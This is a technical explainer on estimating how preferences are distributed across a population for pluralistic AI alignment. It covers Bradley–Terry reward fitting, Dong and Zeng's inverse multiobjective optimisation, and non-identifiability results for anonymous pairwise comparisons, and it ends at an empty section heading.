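# Estimating a Population's Distribution of Preferences as a Target for Pluralistic AI Alignment

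## What is a population's preference distribution?

A preference distribution describes how preferences are spread across a group of people. It shows what share of them care a great deal about one thing, what share care about another, and how many fall in between. Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, on many people's judgments of which answers are better, and those people disagree. Researchers in pluralistic alignment, which tries to make AI systems serve people with different values, want to use that disagreement rather than average the judgments together, so they need to estimate the distribution.

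Suppose people judge a chatbot's answers by two criteria, candour and caution. Each person puts weight w on candour and 1 − w on caution, where w is between 0 and 1. An answer with a candour score of c and a caution score of k is worth wc + (1 − w)k to that person. A user asks whether a business plan is any good, and the chatbot could reply in three ways.

| Answer | Candour | Caution | Worth if w = 0.1 | Worth if w = 0.5 | Worth if w = 0.9 |
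|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Guarded | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Middling | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In a clustered population, everybody's w lies within 0.05 of 0.5, evenly on either side. In a split population, half the people have w = 0.1 and the other half have w = 0.9. The mean weight on candour is 0.5 in both. An answer's worth is linear in w, so its average worth depends only on that mean. The blunt and guarded answers therefore average 0.5 and the middling answer averages 0.6 in both populations.

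A designer who knew only the mean would therefore pick the middling answer for both populations. Everyone in the clustered population likes that answer best, but each person in the split population gets 0.6 from it when another answer would have given them 0.9. A simple switch between blunt and guarded replies would raise the split population from 0.6 to 0.9 and leave the clustered one unchanged, so the designer cannot tell from the mean alone whether the switch is worth building.

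### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

"What people prefer" can refer to four things here. The most detailed is the set of individual raters' weights, where a rater is someone whose choices serve as data about preferences. The mean weight, 0.5 in the example, summarizes these in a single number. The preference distribution gives the number of people at each value of w, but not who they are. The pairwise share is the fraction of a population that prefers one given answer to another, so it describes only one question.

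Pairwise shares can mislead in either direction. Half of each population prefers the blunt answer to the guarded one, so this question cannot distinguish the two populations. A person prefers the middling answer to the blunt one exactly when w is below 0.6, which is true of everyone in the clustered population and half of the split one.

These quantities differ in how much information they contain. If the raters resemble the population, the distribution can be found by counting how many raters have each set of weights. From the distribution one can compute the mean and, given the answers' scores, the pairwise share on any question, but the distribution can't be recovered from a mean or a single share. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) regard the choice among such targets as the central difficulty, ahead of fitting a richer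 model. Their candidates are an average utility, a subgroup's utility, an individual's utility, or some robust aggregate.

Most preference datasets have too few votes per rater to estimate a population's distribution by learning each rater's weights and counting how many raters hold each set. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that describes the site, reports about 240,000 votes from over 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses a later log of 1,795,852 votes from 491,867 voter identifiers, still only about 3.7 each. The typical voter cast fewer votes than that average, since the most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes on the pairs of models studied.

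Three or four votes can locate a person's w only roughly. Each choice between two answers shows at best whether w lies above or below some threshold. Three error-free choices, each selected using the results of the previous ones, would narrow w to an eighth of its range, and four would narrow it to a sixteenth. On Arena, nobody selects the choices this way, because visitors write their own prompts and the platform draws the models. People also make mistakes, and real answers differ in many more than two respects.

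Much preference data is also anonymous, meaning that it does not record which comparisons came from the same rater, or close to it. Arena derives its rater identifiers from network addresses, so two colleagues in one office can appear to be one rater. Its sister service for models that search the web requires no login, according to *Search Arena* (2025). The publishers of HelpSteer2, a widely used set of ratings, released averaged scores for each answer without rater identities, as *Whose Gold?* (2026) points out.

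One exception is MultiPref, a dataset described in *ResponseRank* (2025), which has 10,461 pairs of answers with four judgments on each, all from a pool of 227 people. That is roughly 184 judgments per person, probably enough to learn something about individuals' preferences. But the dataset covers only 227 people, and a chatbot may have many millions of users. Researchers are therefore interested in whether the distribution of preferences can be estimated when individuals' preferences cannot. Research on inverse optimisation, which infers people's aims from their decisions, suggests that it sometimes can.

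### How comparisons train a model

Developers usually use preference data without estimating the distribution of preferences. They show raters two answers to the same prompt and record which one each rater prefers. Each such choice is called a comparison. Comparing two answers is easier than writing an exemplary one from scratch, and comparisons seem to be more stable over time than ratings on an absolute scale. Chen and colleagues tracked votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Between January and August 2024, the share of votes rating both answers as bad rose by 1.91 percentage points a month, while the stronger model's share of votes for one answer over the other showed no trend.

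The developer then fits a reward function, a rule that gives each answer a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

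In the last step, the developer trains the model to produce answers with high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. In the idealised case, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is exactly proportional to its old probability times exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is larger when the penalty is weaker (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). If β is 20, a lead of just 0.1 in reward multiplies the odds of the better-scored answer by about seven, so small errors in the scores can become large differences in behaviour. Some newer methods train the model on comparisons without a separate reward function, but Liu and colleagues note that the best known of these, direct preference optimisation, keeps the same formula and the same assumption of a single underlying score.

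### What one reward function loses

That assumption is harmless when raters mostly agree, but otherwise it treats disagreement as noise. If 60% of people choose A, the fitted model treats everyone as the same kind of person, who picks A 60% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists differences between raters, along with cyclic preferences, as ways real preferences violate the Bradley–Terry formula. Disagreement is also common. In the corpus that *Whose Gold?* examined, two experts judged each item, with ties allowed, and disagreed 50.1% of the time. Two separate pools of raters also differed substantially on individual items but ranked six models identically, so agreement on model rankings can hide a lot of disagreement on individual items.

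The fitted score ranks answers by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory, which is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the answer to a randomly chosen alternative. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning*, assuming that data are unlimited and that every answer can have its own score. Developers who fit such a score therefore adopt a voting rule, usually without intending to. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) more generally treats the loss functions used in training as implicit rules for combining preferences.

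The three answers about the business plan show how much information can be lost. Suppose people always choose the answer worth more to them. In the clustered population, the middling answer wins every comparison and correctly comes first. In the split population, half the people rank the answers blunt, middling, guarded, and the other half rank them in reverse, so every pair of answers divides the population equally. All three answers get the same Borda count and the same fitted score, and training towards reward favours none of them. A population indifferent between the answers would produce identical scores. Even the mean weight would be more useful here, since it at least puts the middling answer ahead at 0.6.

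Strength of feeling is lost too, because a mild preference and a desperate one each count as one choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. Most of its customers come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. When the company trains the chatbot on its customers' comparisons, the chatbot mentions the grant less. Most users are slightly better off, but those who needed the grant are much worse off. This happens because family income affected the choices but was not an input to the reward function. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information hidden context.

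Halpern and colleagues observe that Borda count favours answers with broad acceptance over answers that please a narrow majority and annoy the rest. For many purposes a designer wants such a compromise, but whether they want one depends on facts that the scores leave out. In Halpern and colleagues' example, one answer is worth 2 to everybody and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but a designer who cares about how benefits are shared will prefer the first, and has to know the spread to choose it.

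### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment starts from dissatisfaction with averaging. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argued that standard preference training aims at the "average" human preference and discards variation that should count as signal. They also noted that "pluralistic" could mean at least three things. Wu and Bodhwani's *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of work up to October 2026, still organises the field by this distinction and illustrates it with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

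Under Overton pluralism, a model's response covers the reasonable views on a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Asked about car-free streets, for example, a model would present the case for expanding them broadly, for expanding them with exemptions, and for leaving things as they are. Sorensen and colleagues consider an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Someone has to decide which answers qualify, and deciding badly produces false balance.

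Steerable pluralism means that a model answers from a stated perspective. If it is told to give priority to people with limited mobility, it answers the question about streets from that standpoint and keeps to it. The designer must decide which perspectives to permit. The model may also caricature the people it is asked to represent, and Wu and Bodhwani stress that a label can change a model's answers without bringing them closer to what the people under that label think.

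Distributional pluralism means that a model gives each answer as often as the population does. If 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model should give those answers in those proportions. This is useful for simulating a survey. It is less suitable as a rule for a general chatbot, because the chatbot would express common but harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and someone must first decide which population it should match. A model can also match the population overall while misrepresenting the groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, and a model reverses the two rates. Its overall figure of 50% is correct, but its figure for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

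Most of the work that Wu and Bodhwani could classify concerns distributional or steerable pluralism. Of the 29 papers, 18 address distributional pluralism, 16 steerable and 4 Overton, with some papers counted more than once. Wu and Bodhwani caution that these counts describe their own selection. They treat personalisation, which fits answers to one user, as a related but separate subject, because predicting one person well does not show how a system represents a population.

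*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) objects that all three forms of pluralism describe a set of answers across many users, which no single user ever sees. The split population illustrates the problem for distributional pluralism. A model that matched the population's favourites would choose at random, giving the blunt answer half the time and the guarded answer half the time. Each person would get 0.9 from one answer and 0.1 from the other, an average of 0.5, which is worse than the middling answer that nobody liked best. Steering would give each person 0.9.

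Distributional pluralism also concerns how often answers occur, which is different from how preference weights are distributed across a population. Answer frequencies apply only to the question people were asked, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that for many open-ended questions it is unclear whether frequency data exist. If people carry the same weights from one question to the next, a designer could use the distribution of weights to work out answer frequencies for questions that no survey has asked. The distribution would also indicate which perspectives have enough adherents to deserve a setting of their own.

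## How does inverse optimisation estimate the distribution?

Ordinary optimisation finds the best decision given an objective, such as low cost, and some constraints. Inverse optimisation starts with a decision someone has already made and finds the objectives that would make it the best one available. Geophysicists seem to have been the first to study such problems, in the 1970s, according to *On the feasibility of generalized inverse linear programs* (2025). Transport planners use the same idea when they count the cars on each road and infer how many people travel between each pair of places.

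A decision usually fits a range of objectives. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025) defines the "inverse-feasible set" as all the parameter values for which the observed decision is optimal. Among the three answers about the business plan, picking the blunt one implies a weight on candour of at least 0.6, the middling one a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, and the guarded one a weight of 0.4 or less.

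A menu with more options narrows these ranges. Suppose the chatbot had a slider, x, running from 0 (guarded) to 1 (blunt), and an answer at x scored 1 − (1 − x)² for candour and 1 − x² for caution. A person with weight w on candour would do best by setting the slider at x = w. A single setting would reveal each person's weight, and a histogram of everyone's settings would be the preference distribution. The clustered population's settings would all fall between 0.45 and 0.55, while the split population's would be at 0.1 and 0.9.

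Real decisions are harder to interpret than this slider example because the analyst may not know how the options score on each criterion, and people make mistakes.

### Disagreement treated as error

Most work on inverse optimisation assumes that everybody has the same objective and that their decisions differ because of errors. For example, *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) treats every observation as a noisy solution to one problem with one unknown set of parameters. This assumption is reasonable for repeated decisions by a single person, but not for a population whose members disagree.

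Dong and Zeng (2018), in *Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization*, give an example of how inverse optimisation can go badly wrong. People choose a point (x₁, x₂) in a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−0.2, 1.2) and (1.2, −0.2). Everyone wants both coordinates to be low, but lowering one eventually raises the other, so people who weigh them differently choose different points. All the sensible choices lie on the two edges that meet at (0, 0).

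Suppose half the people choose points spread evenly along the outer half of one of these edges, and the rest do the same on the other. Their average choice is (0.375, 0.375), which lies inside the triangle. An interior point is optimal only under the trivial linear objective that ranks all points equally. If the estimate must lie on the boundary, the best fit is (0.5, 0.5), on the far edge. That point is optimal only for someone who wants x₁ + x₂ to be as large as possible, which is the opposite of what everybody wants.

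### What Dong and Zeng claim

Dong and Zeng instead assume that people share the same criteria but weight them differently. They write that their approach can reveal the distribution of preferences across the population "if suitable conditions hold". They say this matters when precise inference about every decision maker is "practically unnecessary or infeasible".

Two years later, Dong and Zeng (2020) restated the point in *Inverse Multiobjective Optimization Through Online Learning*. They argue that a company with many customers needs to understand the distribution of preferences more than it needs to estimate each customer's utility function precisely. They call such precise estimates "practically infeasible or unnecessary" in that case, without repeating the earlier condition.

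Dong and Zeng do not prove that the distribution can be learned even where individuals' weights cannot, though a reader could take these statements to mean that. Their result is different because of how their method works.

### From decisions to a histogram

Dong and Zeng start by assuming that people make efficient, or Pareto optimal, decisions, apart from some error. A decision is efficient if no available alternative is better on one criterion without being worse on another.

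They find efficient decisions by solving a weighted-sum problem. Dong and Zeng write each criterion as a cost, so that lower is better, and look for the available decision x that minimises

w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + w_p f_p(x)

where f₁ to f_p are the criteria and w₁ to w_p are a person's weights. Any set of positive weights leads to an efficient decision. The reverse holds if the problem is convex, which means roughly that people can choose mixtures of the available options and that a mixture never costs more than the average of its ingredients. In that case every efficient decision is optimal for some set of weights, so an analyst can trace out all the efficient decisions by varying the weights.

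Nobody can try every possible weight, so Dong and Zeng use a grid of K candidates. With two criteria and K = 41, the weight on the first criterion takes the values 0, 0.025, 0.05 and so on up to 1. The analyst also makes a guess, θ, at whatever is unknown about the problem, such as the return that investors expect from each share. For each candidate weight, a computer finds the optimal decision x_k(θ). The loss for an observed decision y is the squared distance to the nearest of these:

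l_K(y, θ) = min over k of ‖y − x_k(θ)‖²

The analyst then chooses the θ that makes the average loss over all N observed decisions as small as possible:

(1/N) Σᵢ minₖ ‖yᵢ − x_k(θ)‖²

This fit also matches each decision to the candidate weight whose optimal decision lies nearest. The estimated share of the population at each candidate weight is the number of decisions matched to that weight, divided by N. If 1,200 of 10,000 decisions lie nearest to the optimal decision for a weight of 0.5, the estimated share at that weight is 12%. On the chatbot's slider, with candidate weights 0.1 apart, a setting of 0.43 would count towards 0.4. An analyst who already knows that certain people are averse to risk can match their decisions only to weights in the relevant part of the grid.

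The procedure closely resembles K-means clustering, a standard way to sort data into K groups. Both alternate between assigning each data point, here a decision, to the nearest centre and adjusting the centres to fit. K-means places each centre at the average of its group's members, whereas each of Dong and Zeng's centres must be the optimal decision for its own candidate weight, and changing θ moves all of them together.

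The resemblance saves a great deal of computing. For a given grouping, the average loss equals

(1/N) Σₖ nₖ(‖ȳₖ − xₖ‖² + Vₖ)

where nₖ is the number of decisions in group k, ȳₖ is their average and Vₖ is their variance. The variances don't depend on θ, so adjusting θ requires only the size and average of each group. In one of Dong and Zeng's tests, solving the original problem directly took about 90 minutes for just 100 decisions and six candidate weights. They used the clustering approach on 50,000 decisions. It stops after a finite number of steps, though it may stop at a solution that is only locally the best.

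### What the theorems prove

Dong and Zeng's most general result is that the average loss of the fitted model approaches the lowest that any θ could achieve as the numbers of decisions and candidate weights grow. This holds even when the decisions contain errors. But a low loss only means that the observed decisions lie close to the estimated efficient set, so it doesn't guarantee that the estimated weights are right.

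Theorem 5 gives conditions under which the estimate of θ is consistent, meaning that it approaches the true value as the data grow:

- The criteria are strongly convex, so their costs curve upwards everywhere. Each set of weights then has exactly one optimal decision, and a small change in the weights moves it only a little.
- The data contain no noise, so every observed decision is exactly efficient.
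- The problem is identifiable. In general, this means that unlimited data of the given kind would determine the answer uniquely. Here it means that the true efficient set does not fit inside the efficient set for any other value of θ.

The proof also needs observed decisions from every part of the efficient set, although Dong and Zeng do not list this as a condition. In the split population, everyone would choose one of two points, and many wrong values of θ might produce efficient sets that pass through both.

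Theorem 6 also requires that different weights always lead to different decisions. When all these conditions hold, the estimated weight for almost every decision approaches the true weight of the person who made it.

Under the conditions of Theorem 6, the analyst can recover the weight behind each person's decision and then estimate the distribution by counting those weights. Dong and Zeng do not prove that the distribution can be learned when individual weights cannot.

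Many people's decisions together can identify the criteria they share. One decision cannot reveal both the criteria and the weights, because some combination of the two will always explain it, as *Multi-Agent Inverse Learning for Sensor Networks* (2025) points out for a system of several agents. Once the criteria are known, a single decision per person is enough to find that person's weights. This requires far less data than collecting hundreds of ratings from everybody, and the analyst never needs to know which decisions came from the same person.

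However, the resulting histogram describes decisions rather than people. Dong and Zeng observe in their online-learning paper that a customer may buy different things from the same range at different times because the customer's weights have shifted. A histogram of purchases would mix these shifts with differences between customers, and it would count frequent buyers more than once.

### Choices between two answers

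AI developers mostly collect comparisons, which violate the conditions of Theorem 6. A rater choosing between two answers cannot pick a mixture of them, so the set of options is not convex. And with only two possible decisions, a wide range of weights must lead to each one.

Suppose an analyst nevertheless applied the method to the choice between the blunt and guarded answers, using ten candidate weights from 0.05 to 0.95. The blunt answer is optimal for 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, so a rater who chose it matches all five equally well. Dong and Zeng recommend breaking ties by a consistent rule, such as taking the first candidate on the list. Taking the first would assign 0.55 to every rater who chose the blunt answer and 0.05 to every rater who chose the guarded one.

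The clustered and split populations would both wrongly appear to have half their members at 0.05 and half at 0.55. Asking more raters the same question wouldn't help, because the histogram depends on the rule for breaking ties. Learning more from binary choices requires varied questions, several answers per rater, or further assumptions about the shape of the distribution.

### Tests on simulated people

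In Dong and Zeng's most successful test, 10,000 simulated investors divided their money among eight shares. Each investor wanted a high expected return and a low risk, both calculated from data on real blue-chip shares. Dong and Zeng drew each investor's weight on return from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. They computed the best portfolio for that weight and rounded each holding to the nearest thousandth. Then they treated five of the eight expected returns as unknown and tried to recover those returns and the distribution of weights.

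| | True value | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean weight on return | 0.5 | 0.5012 | 0.4992 to 0.5032 |
| Standard deviation | 0.1 | 0.1013 | 0.0999 to 0.1027 |

These estimates used 41 candidate weights. With the same weights, the error in the estimated returns fell from 0.0220 for 100 investors to 0.0016 for 10,000.

The test goes slightly beyond the theorems, since the return criterion is linear rather than strongly convex and rounding adds a kind of noise. It was otherwise easy, because the investors behaved exactly as the model assumes apart from rounding errors, and very few had weights near 0 or 1.

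In another test, 50,000 simulated people each chose a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂) to balance two quadratic criteria, with weights spread evenly between 0 and 1. Dong and Zeng added random errors of up to 0.25 to each number. The estimated distribution of weights should have been flat throughout, but it was roughly flat only in the middle and inaccurate near 0 and 1.

The formulas for the optimal decisions explain why. A person with weight w on the first criterion wants

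x₁ = (6 − 9w)/(2 − w) and x₂ = (5 − 6w)/(1 + w)

but neither number can be negative, and x₂ cannot exceed 3. Both formulas give zero or less once w reaches 5/6, so everyone from there upwards chooses (0, 0). That is a sixth of the population, and no amount of data on these decisions could distinguish a weight of 0.85 from a weight of 1. At the other end, everyone with a weight below 2/9 has x₂ = 3, and their choices of x₁ all fall between 2.25 and 3.

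Dong and Zeng call this a boundary effect and consider it an essential challenge for learning several objectives at once. It would also affect the chatbot's slider if the slider stopped at 0.8. Everyone who wanted a blunter answer would choose 0.8, and the data would not show how strongly each of them preferred bluntness.

### Identical decisions, different weights

Another problem in the quadratic test was that the method misestimated the first criterion, whose linear terms had true coefficients of 3 and 1 but estimated coefficients of about 1.83 and 0.00. The estimated efficient set still matched the true one almost perfectly. With the wrong criteria, a person whose true weight was 0.67 would get an estimated weight of about 0.77. The error was hard to see in the flat histogram because a flat distribution still looks fairly flat after part of it is stretched.

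Dong and Zeng give an exact example of the same difficulty. One problem has the criteria

f₁ = x₁² + 2x₂² + 6x₁ + 2x₂
f₂ = 2x₁² + x₂² − 12x₁ − 10x₂

and another, with the same available options, has the criteria

g₁ = 7x₁² + 11x₂² + 18x₁
g₂ = 12x₁² + 6x₂² − 72x₁ − 60x₂

(The paper prints 19x₁ in g₁, but its solutions require 18x₁.) The two problems have exactly the same efficient set. The reason is that g₁ = 5f₁ + f₂ and g₂ = 6f₂, so g₁ is mostly f₁ with a little f₂ mixed in. A person who puts weight v on g₁ therefore minimises

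v g₁ + (1 − v) g₂ = 5v f₁ + (6 − 5v) f₂

Dividing by six gives a weight of 5v/6 on f₁, so a weight of w on f₁ becomes a weight of 6w/5 on g₁. Someone who chooses x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 4/3 has a weight of 0.5 on f₁ in the original problem and 0.6 on g₁ in the other, and the decision is equally good evidence for both. People with a weight above 5/6 on f₁ would need an impossible weight above 1 on g₁, but they all choose (0, 0), and a weight of 1 on g₁ explains that choice.

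The ambiguity affects the whole distribution. If the weights on f₁ had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the weights on g₁ would have a mean of about 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.12.

This doesn't affect predictions for anyone with a weight below 5/6 on f₁, because the two descriptions rank every possible option in the same order. But it can mislead someone who treats the weights themselves as a finding. For example, an analyst of chatbot preferences might infer a criterion that is mostly candour with some caution mixed in, call it "candour", and report that the average person cares more about candour than about caution. If the criteria had separated candour from caution, the same data would have shown that the average person cares about both equally.

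Dong and Zeng provide a test for such cases. It searches for the value of θ furthest from the estimate under which the estimated efficient decisions remain efficient. If that value differs from the estimate at all, the problem is probably not identifiable. In that case, they suggest collecting more data or learning more about the criteria or people's weights.

The last of these remedies cannot help estimate the weights, because it requires knowing them already. In a test with three linear criteria, several sets of criteria produced the same efficient set, so more data could not help. Even with two of the criteria fixed in advance, Dong and Zeng recovered the third only when they also supplied the true weight behind each of 200 decisions. Gebken and Peitz (2019), in *Inverse multiobjective optimization*, likewise take the weights behind each decision as given when they infer unknown criteria.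 They also warn that the problem has many degenerate solutions unless the analyst restricts the form of the criteria.

An analyst who wants to estimate the distribution of weights therefore has good reason to decide on the criteria first, using separate evidence about how candid or cautious each answer is.

### Noise that looks like disagreement

Even when the criteria are known, errors in the decisions can distort the estimated distribution. Matching each decision to the nearest optimal one removes the part of an error that moves the decision away from the efficient set. But an error can also move a decision along the efficient set, to a point that would have been optimal for someone with different weights, and the method then records the wrong weights.

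The effect can be large in the slider example. Suppose everybody's true weight is 0.5, but people set the slider carelessly, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1. The method would report a distribution of weights with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.1. It reported almost the same mean and standard deviation for the simulated investors, who really did disagree. In the clustered population, the true standard deviation is about 0.03, and the same errors would raise the estimate to about 0.10.

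Collecting more decisions doesn't solve this, because the histogram converges to the blurred distribution rather than the true one. If we knew the size of the errors, we could correct for them, for example by subtracting their variance, but a single decision per person provides no direct evidence of their size.

Dong and Zeng's tests could hardly have detected the problem. In the investor test, the investors made almost no errors. The quadratic test had substantial errors, but its true distribution was flat, and blurring a flat distribution barely changes it except near the ends. A more demanding test would combine large errors with a population split into two distinct groups and check whether the method still finds both.

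This makes it harder to choose between the two accounts of disagreement. Traditional inverse optimisation treats differences in people's weights as noise, but nearest-point matching can mistake noise for real differences, which could lead a developer to build separate settings for groups that do not exist.

### Later versions and recent work

Dong and Zeng's online-learning paper adapts the method to decisions that arrive one at a time. After each decision yₜ, the program chooses the new estimate of θ by minimising

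½‖θ − θₜ‖² + ηₜ l_K(yₜ, θ)

The first term keeps the new estimate close to the old one, θₜ, and the second improves its fit to the latest decision. The learning rate ηₜ shrinks over time, so later decisions change the estimate less. When the process ends, the analyst matches all the decisions to candidate weights as before.

In tests with 1,000 simulated people, this version recovered a roughly normal distribution of investors' weights. When the weights were evenly spread, its estimate had the same distortion at the ends of the range. Dong and Zeng also prove that the gap between its total loss and that of the best fixed θ grows only with the square root of the number of decisions. The proof applies to an idealised version that uses the complete efficient set instead of a grid, and it covers the loss, not the distribution of weights.

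Dong and Zeng (2020), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Inverse Multiobjective Optimization*, make the method more robust to unreliable data. They consider every distribution of decisions within a certain distance of the observed one, where distance measures how far the data would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. They then choose the θ that minimises the worst-case loss over these distributions. This should protect the estimate of θ from a few outliers in a small sample. But the guarantee is again about the loss, so it does not show that the estimated weights are closer to the truth.

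*Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (2026) also produces a probability distribution over parameters, but this distribution describes how unsure the analyst is about parameters that everyone shares. It normally narrows as data accumulate, whereas studying more people does not reduce a population's disagreement. Some of the paper's experiments vary the parameters at random around a common direction. A population with differing weights could generate very similar data, but the paper models the variation as error.

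In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) simulated small societies whose members weigh values differently, and tried to sort the members into groups with similar weights. In one society, firefighters balance professional practice against saving lives at all costs. The data are comparisons between two courses of action, which are much closer to the data people use to train chatbots than portfolio choices are.

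Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues reduce the ambiguity about criteria by asking more questions. Each simulated person says which course of action they prefer overall and which is better on each value separately. The answers about each value help determine what the criteria mean, so the researchers can use the overall preferences to find the weights. They assume that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ mainly in how much they care about it.

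The firefighter society had 15 members with five different sets of weights. The method found four groups in eight of ten runs and five in the other two. On comparisons held back for testing, each member's group predicted that member's overall preferences about 97% of the time. In a second society, where drivers balance speed of arrival, safety and comfort, 28 members had 14 different sets of weights. The method reduced these to between four and six groups, with about 91% accuracy.

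The sizes of these groups give a rough estimate of the preference distribution, but the method needs a lot of data. Each simulated person supplied 100 overall comparisons at the start and another 100 for each value, and the program asked further questions as it learned. Few Chatbot Arena voters supply nearly that many comparisons. The method also requires linking each answer to the person who gave it.

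The method also assigns each person to only one group, so it cannot represent uncertainty about which group someone belongs to. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report cases in which two groups had different preference weights but the same best course of action.

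## Can anonymous comparisons reveal the distribution?

Without further assumptions, anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the distribution, however many there are. Under Dong and Zeng's conditions, a single decision reveals a person's weights, so they can ignore who made it. A comparison reveals only which of two answers the rater preferred. If a new, randomly drawn rater makes each comparison, collecting more comparisons only makes the estimates of the pairwise shares more exact. Anonymous comparisons can therefore reveal the distribution only if the pairwise shares determine it.

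### Same shares, different populations

Suppose every rater ranks three answers, A, B and C, and always chooses the higher-ranked answer in a comparison. In a polarised population, half the raters rank them A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In a mixed population, all six possible rankings are equally common.

| | Polarised | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer A to B | 50% | 50% |
| Prefer A to C | 50% | 50% |
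| Prefer B to C | 50% | 50% |
| Rank A first | 50% | 33% |
| Rank B first | 0% | 33% |
| Rank C first | 50% | 33% |

A chatbot that gave each answer as often as people rank it first would never give B to the polarised population, but would give it to the mixed one a third of the time. Nobody could tell from anonymous comparisons which chatbot to build. A set of reward functions trained to match the pairwise shares could fit either population.

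Pairwise shares are too few to determine the population's distribution of rankings. Three answers have six possible rankings, whose frequencies must sum to one, so describing the population takes five numbers. The comparisons supply only three, one for each pair of answers. With ten answers, describing the population takes 3,628,799 numbers, and the comparisons supply 45.

Anonymous comparisons don't show how one person's choices relate to each other. Everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in the polarised population, but only a third of those who prefer A to B do so in the mixed population.

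The polarised population has the same rankings as the split population in the chatbot example, with the blunt, middling and guarded answers as A, B and C. The mixed population could not occur in that example, because no weighting of candour and caution puts the middling answer last. An analyst who knew the criteria and the answers' scores could therefore rule out the mixed population. The impossibility applies to analysts who must allow for every ranking.

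### An old problem in random utility theory

In economics, random utility theory treats each choice as the result of a ranking drawn at random from a fixed distribution, which can describe many people or one person whose tastes fluctuate. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) traces the theory to work by Block and Marschak in 1960 and credits Fishburn (1998) with showing that choice data do not generally determine the distribution.

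The difficulty remains even if people choose from longer menus. With three answers, asking people to pick their favourite of all three would reveal the first-choice shares, and these together with the pairwise shares determine how common each ranking is. But with four answers, even the choices from every possible menu can be too little. Consider these two populations:

- Half the people rank the answers A, B, C, D and half rank them B, A, D, C.
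- Half the people rank the answers A, B, D, C and half rank them B, A, C, D.

In both populations, people split evenly between A and B when both are on the menu. If only one of the two is available, everyone picks it, and if neither is, people split evenly between C and D. Every menu therefore produces the same shares in both populations, even though they have no ranking in common. The populations differ in whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. For a chatbot, the difference could be whether the same people want bluntness about business and about health.

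Later economists found restrictions on preferences that make the distribution unique, but they had to assume those restrictions in addition to the choice data.

### How a 60% share can hide the average

A developer might settle for learning which answer has the higher average reward, rather than the whole distribution. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give a reason for focusing on the average in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. A person's choices depend only on the differences between their scores, so adding a constant to all of those scores leaves the choices unchanged. They prove that, under weak conditions, a way of combining people's scores gives the same ranking whatever constants are added only if it is a weighted sum, and the average is the obvious one to use.

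But anonymous comparisons may not even show which answer scores higher on average. Suppose people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, and everyone favours A over B by 0.405 points. They then choose A 60% of the time.

Now suppose instead that 65% of people favour A by 2.485 points and 35% favour B by 10 points. The first group chooses A about 92.3% of the time and the second almost never does, so A's share is

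0.65 × 0.923 + 0.35 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.60

and A's average lead is

0.65 × 2.485 − 0.35 × 10 ≈ −1.9

The comparisons look the same as before, but B is now ahead by about 1.9 points on average.

This can happen because the formula's choice probabilities barely change once preferences are strong. Someone who favours B by 5 points chooses it 99.3% of the time, and doubling the lead to 10 points raises this by less than one percentage point. If the minority favoured B by only 4 points, A's share would rise to just 60.6%, but A would then be ahead by about 0.2 points on average.

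The direction of the average can be hidden in this way only if the groups differ in size or there are more than two of them. With two groups of equal size, if A's share is above half, one group must choose A more reliably than the other chooses B. A's lead in the first group must then be larger than B's lead in the second, so the average also favors A.

A limit on the strength of preferences would also help. If nobody favoured either answer by more than 4 points, a 60% share would guarantee that A was ahead on average, though possibly by very little. The comparisons cannot confirm such a limit, because a few people with much stronger preferences would hardly change the shares.

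A 10-point preference may also not be a strong one. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a large lead means that someone chooses very consistently, but a person might consistently prefer one spelling of a word without caring much about it. In that case, even the true average of these scores would be a poor measure of how much people care.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

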